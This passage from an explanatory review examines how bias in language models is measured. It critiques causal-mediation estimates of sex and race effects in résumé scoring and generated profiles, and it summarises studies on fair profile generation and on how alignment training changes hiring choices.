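The first row of the table is puzzling because the true direct effect has to be zero. Without a photo, sex and race influence the text of these résumés only through the listed mediators, which include the name. The rules for writing education, work history and contact details use age, qualifications, name and state, so two applicants who match on all of these get résumés that differ only by chance, whatever their sex.

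Yu and colleagues suggest that the 49 cases arise because the models infer sex or race from names or education and then use that inference. The models may well do that, but the influence then runs through the name or the education, so it belongs to the other two parts.

A better explanation is that the analysis used broad categories instead of the exact mediators. To make estimation stable, Yu and colleagues sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral groups, and by the generation they suggest. They sorted surnames into four groups, states into four regions and seven levels of education into three. A name counts as female-typical if more than 75 percent of the people with it are women, so the group includes some names that are almost never given to boys and others that often are.

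Suppose the female-typical group contains only two names. All 320 people called Mary are women, and the 100 called Robin are 80 women and 20 men. A model gives every Mary 70 points and every Robin 75. The women in the group average 71 points and the men 75. Holding the name group fixed therefore leaves a 4-point "direct effect" of sex, although the model gives male and female Robins the same score.

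Scarce data can cause the same error. To separate the direct effect from the proxy effect, the analyst must estimate how men with women's names would score, and there are few such men. An estimate that is 3 points too high makes the direct effect 3 points too high and the proxy effect 3 points too low. The published estimates fit this pattern. For résumés without photos, the direct effect of sex exceeds 2 points in either direction in eight cases, and the proxy effect has the opposite sign in all eight. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scores accountants' résumés as text, for example, the direct effect is 5.3 points in favour of men and the proxy effect is 6.2 points in favour of women.

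Yu and colleagues say they have not tested whether their method recovers a known bias. The résumés without photos provide a partial test, because the true direct effect there is known to be zero. Sampling error alone would produce about 4 false findings in 80, but the method produced 49.

Adding the direct and proxy effects largely avoids the problem, because errors of this kind cancel out. The table shows this sum, in points, for software developers with text résumés. Positive numbers mean an advantage for men.

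| Model | Total | Through qualifications | Through proxies | Direct | Proxies and direct together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.2 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 2.7 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −2.1 |

The direct effect varies across models, but the figures in the last column are close. Men gain points from their recorded qualifications and lose between 1.6 and 2.1 points in other ways, probably mostly through their names. In GPT-4o-mini's scores, the gain and the loss cancel almost exactly.

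This is one of the six cases of cancellation that Yu and colleagues report. All six come from résumés without photos, so none can involve a real direct effect. In this case, the influence of qualifications and the influence of names cancel each other out.

The estimate of the effect through qualifications also has weaknesses. If women in the middle education group more often have a bachelor's degree and men an associate's degree, that difference is counted as part of the direct effect. The profiles describe people who already work in the occupation, and sex influences who becomes a nurse or a labourer. The men and women in each group are therefore selected differently, as with the law school applicants discussed earlier.

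Grouping names can also hide which name matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four models on medical cases and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The one apparent pattern came from a single name. The tests could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, so the result is weak evidence that the models are unbiased.

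### Measuring effects in generated text

A model that scores résumés supplies only the outcome, but one that writes about people also supplies the mediators, and sometimes the background variables and the protected attribute itself. If someone asks for a story about a 24-year-old white woman that mentions her education, her income and whether she smokes marijuana every month, the model has to make up all three. Its assumptions about any of them can change the gap between groups.

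In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) separates these assumptions by replacing the real world's equations with the model's in stages. At first, the model supplies only the outcome, and everything else about a person comes from a survey. Next, the model supplies the mediators too, and finally it supplies everything. A second language model reads each story and records the values in it. At each stage, Plečko calculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects and compares them with those in the survey.

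The study covered ten models with publicly available weights and three US surveys, and sampled 8,192 people from each survey. Two of the results are below, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the rate was higher among Black and Hispanic people than among white people.

| Effect | Marijuana use, survey | Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | Diabetes, survey | Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
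| Direct | −3.8 | +4.3 | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Indirect | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | −6.3 |
| Spurious | +1.8 | +6.7 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Sum | −1.8 | +10.6 | +3.2 | −9.7 |

Gemma generated only the mediators and the outcome, while Qwen generated every variable. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people use marijuana less often than white people of the same age, sex, education and income, but in Gemma's stories they use it more often. Qwen's stories reverse both the direct and the indirect effect on diabetes, so a health service that tested its software on them would be preparing for patients unlike its own.

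Plečko also counted how many of the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in the surveys were larger or reversed in each model. Depending on the model, between 15 and 44 percent were larger and between 7 and 44 percent were reversed. The counts don't account for uncertainty. For example, the indirect effect on marijuana use counts as reversed in Gemma because it was +0.2 in the survey and −0.4 in the model, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The reversals in the direct effects are more convincing, because the confidence intervals for both the survey and the model exclude zero.

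### Generating profiles without chosen effects

Making Gemma match the survey would correct its stereotype, but it would also reproduce every real disparity. Okanović and colleagues, including Plečko, developed a method that lets users remove some of these disparities and keep others. In their main example, an analyst wants to test an employment-support service with invented applicants. The analyst gives a language model each applicant's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. Sex should not directly influence employment or salary, but differences that arise through education may stay.

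The method, Causally Fair Generation, works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The program fits a statistical model of those variables to survey data.
3. It obtains a causal graph, either from a library or from another language model.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which mediators to permit.
5. The program adjusts the survey data accordingly and draws a complete record from the result.
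6. The language model writes a story around that record.

The adjustment assumes that people keep their rank when the attribute changes, so that a woman with a typical salary for her age and education would have a typical salary as a man.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B on three surveys and an artificial population whose equations they knew. When they removed nothing, the gaps in the stories were within 0.7 points of the true gaps on average, compared with 4 to 12 points for ordinary prompting. Telling the model the correct probabilities was not a reliable substitute, since it raised Llama's average error for final outcomes from 4.1 to 12.4 points.

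The next table shows the average size of each effect on the final outcome, in percentage points, before and after removal.

| Removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect effect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious effect | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The four models gave very similar results, which is not very surprising because the program chooses every requested value before the model starts writing. In the tests, at least 98.7 percent of these values appeared correctly in the stories. The method makes the stories fair by taking the choice of facts away from the language model, but it does not change what the model would assume about people when it has to choose the facts itself, as it does when it scores a résumé.

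The method was less clearly successful at keeping the paths through education. In the artificial population, the gap in low salaries between women and men was 9.3 points. Removing everything except the paths through education reduced it to about 4. But when Okanović and colleagues removed only the indirect effects that bypass education, the indirect effect hardly changed, going from 7.0 points to 7.3. It should have fallen, because sex also influences salary through employment alone in this population. They note that their totals do not separate permitted effects from effects that the method failed to remove.

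Users can also ask for a cause when they know its effects. The analyst might describe a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree, a full-time job and a salary of $52,000, and ask for the person's sex. Suppose half of 40-year-olds are women, and 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women earn more than $50,000. A model that reflected these figures would output "man" for 60 percent of the people above that salary.

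Causally Fair Generation first moves to the adjusted population and only then looks up the answer. If the user has removed every effect of sex, 60 percent of both groups earn more than $50,000, and someone with a high salary is equally likely to be a man or a woman. Okanović and colleagues prove that in this case the answer depends only on background variables such as age:

P(sex | age, education, employment, salary) = P(sex | age)

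A request is harder to handle when the user supplies a real woman's education and asks for her salary, because her education already reflects any influence sex had on it. The program can either replace the education the user supplied or combine it with an adjusted salary, but the second option produces a profile that belongs to neither population.

### What alignment training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and social norms, a step often called alignment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models before and after this step. They generated candidates for 177 occupations and made eight versions of each résumé, each openly stating a different combination of sex, race and disability. They then asked 29 models to choose between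 pairs of candidates.

If two candidates were otherwise identical, the 20 aligned models would choose the woman over the man about 53 percent of the time, the Black candidate over the white one 52 percent, and the disabled candidate over the non-disabled one 48 percent. In experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 percent fewer.

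Wang and colleagues compared aligned and unaligned versions of ten models. They report that alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 percent and the penalty for disability by 152 percent. But it also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent, because the unaligned models chose almost at random. Relative to the weight of one year of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew much less, and the penalty for disability shrank.

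| Attribute | Log odds before | Log odds after | Years of education before | Years of education after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Relative to education, alignment barely changed the weight of sex and race and nearly halved the weight of disability. The paper's percentages still correctly show how much a label changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, but they mostly reflect that aligned models respond more strongly to everything in a résumé.

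The design isolates the direct effect well because Wang and colleagues drew qualifications independently of sex, race and disability, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the results. The paired models also differ mainly in their later training. The résumés state the attributes and contain no names, so the results do not show how the models would respond to a name or an address.

Stating an attribute may affect models differently from implying it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using only names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference that survived correction. Hiring ratings slightly favored Black names, but that difference did not survive correction either. The models also recognized nearly all of the undisguised tests as tests. Because the studies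 used different models and tasks, the contrast between their results does not prove that stating an attribute has more influence than implying it.

Neither design can measure an effect through qualifications, because both give every group the same qualifications. That effect could easily be larger than the direct one. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a year of work experience adds 0.52 to an aligned model's log odds of choosing a candidate, while being a woman adds 0.12, so less than three months of extra experience offsets a woman's advantage. If the men who applied for a job had a year more experience on average, the same models would tend to choose men. An employer would need data on the groups' actual qualifications to find out whether this happens.
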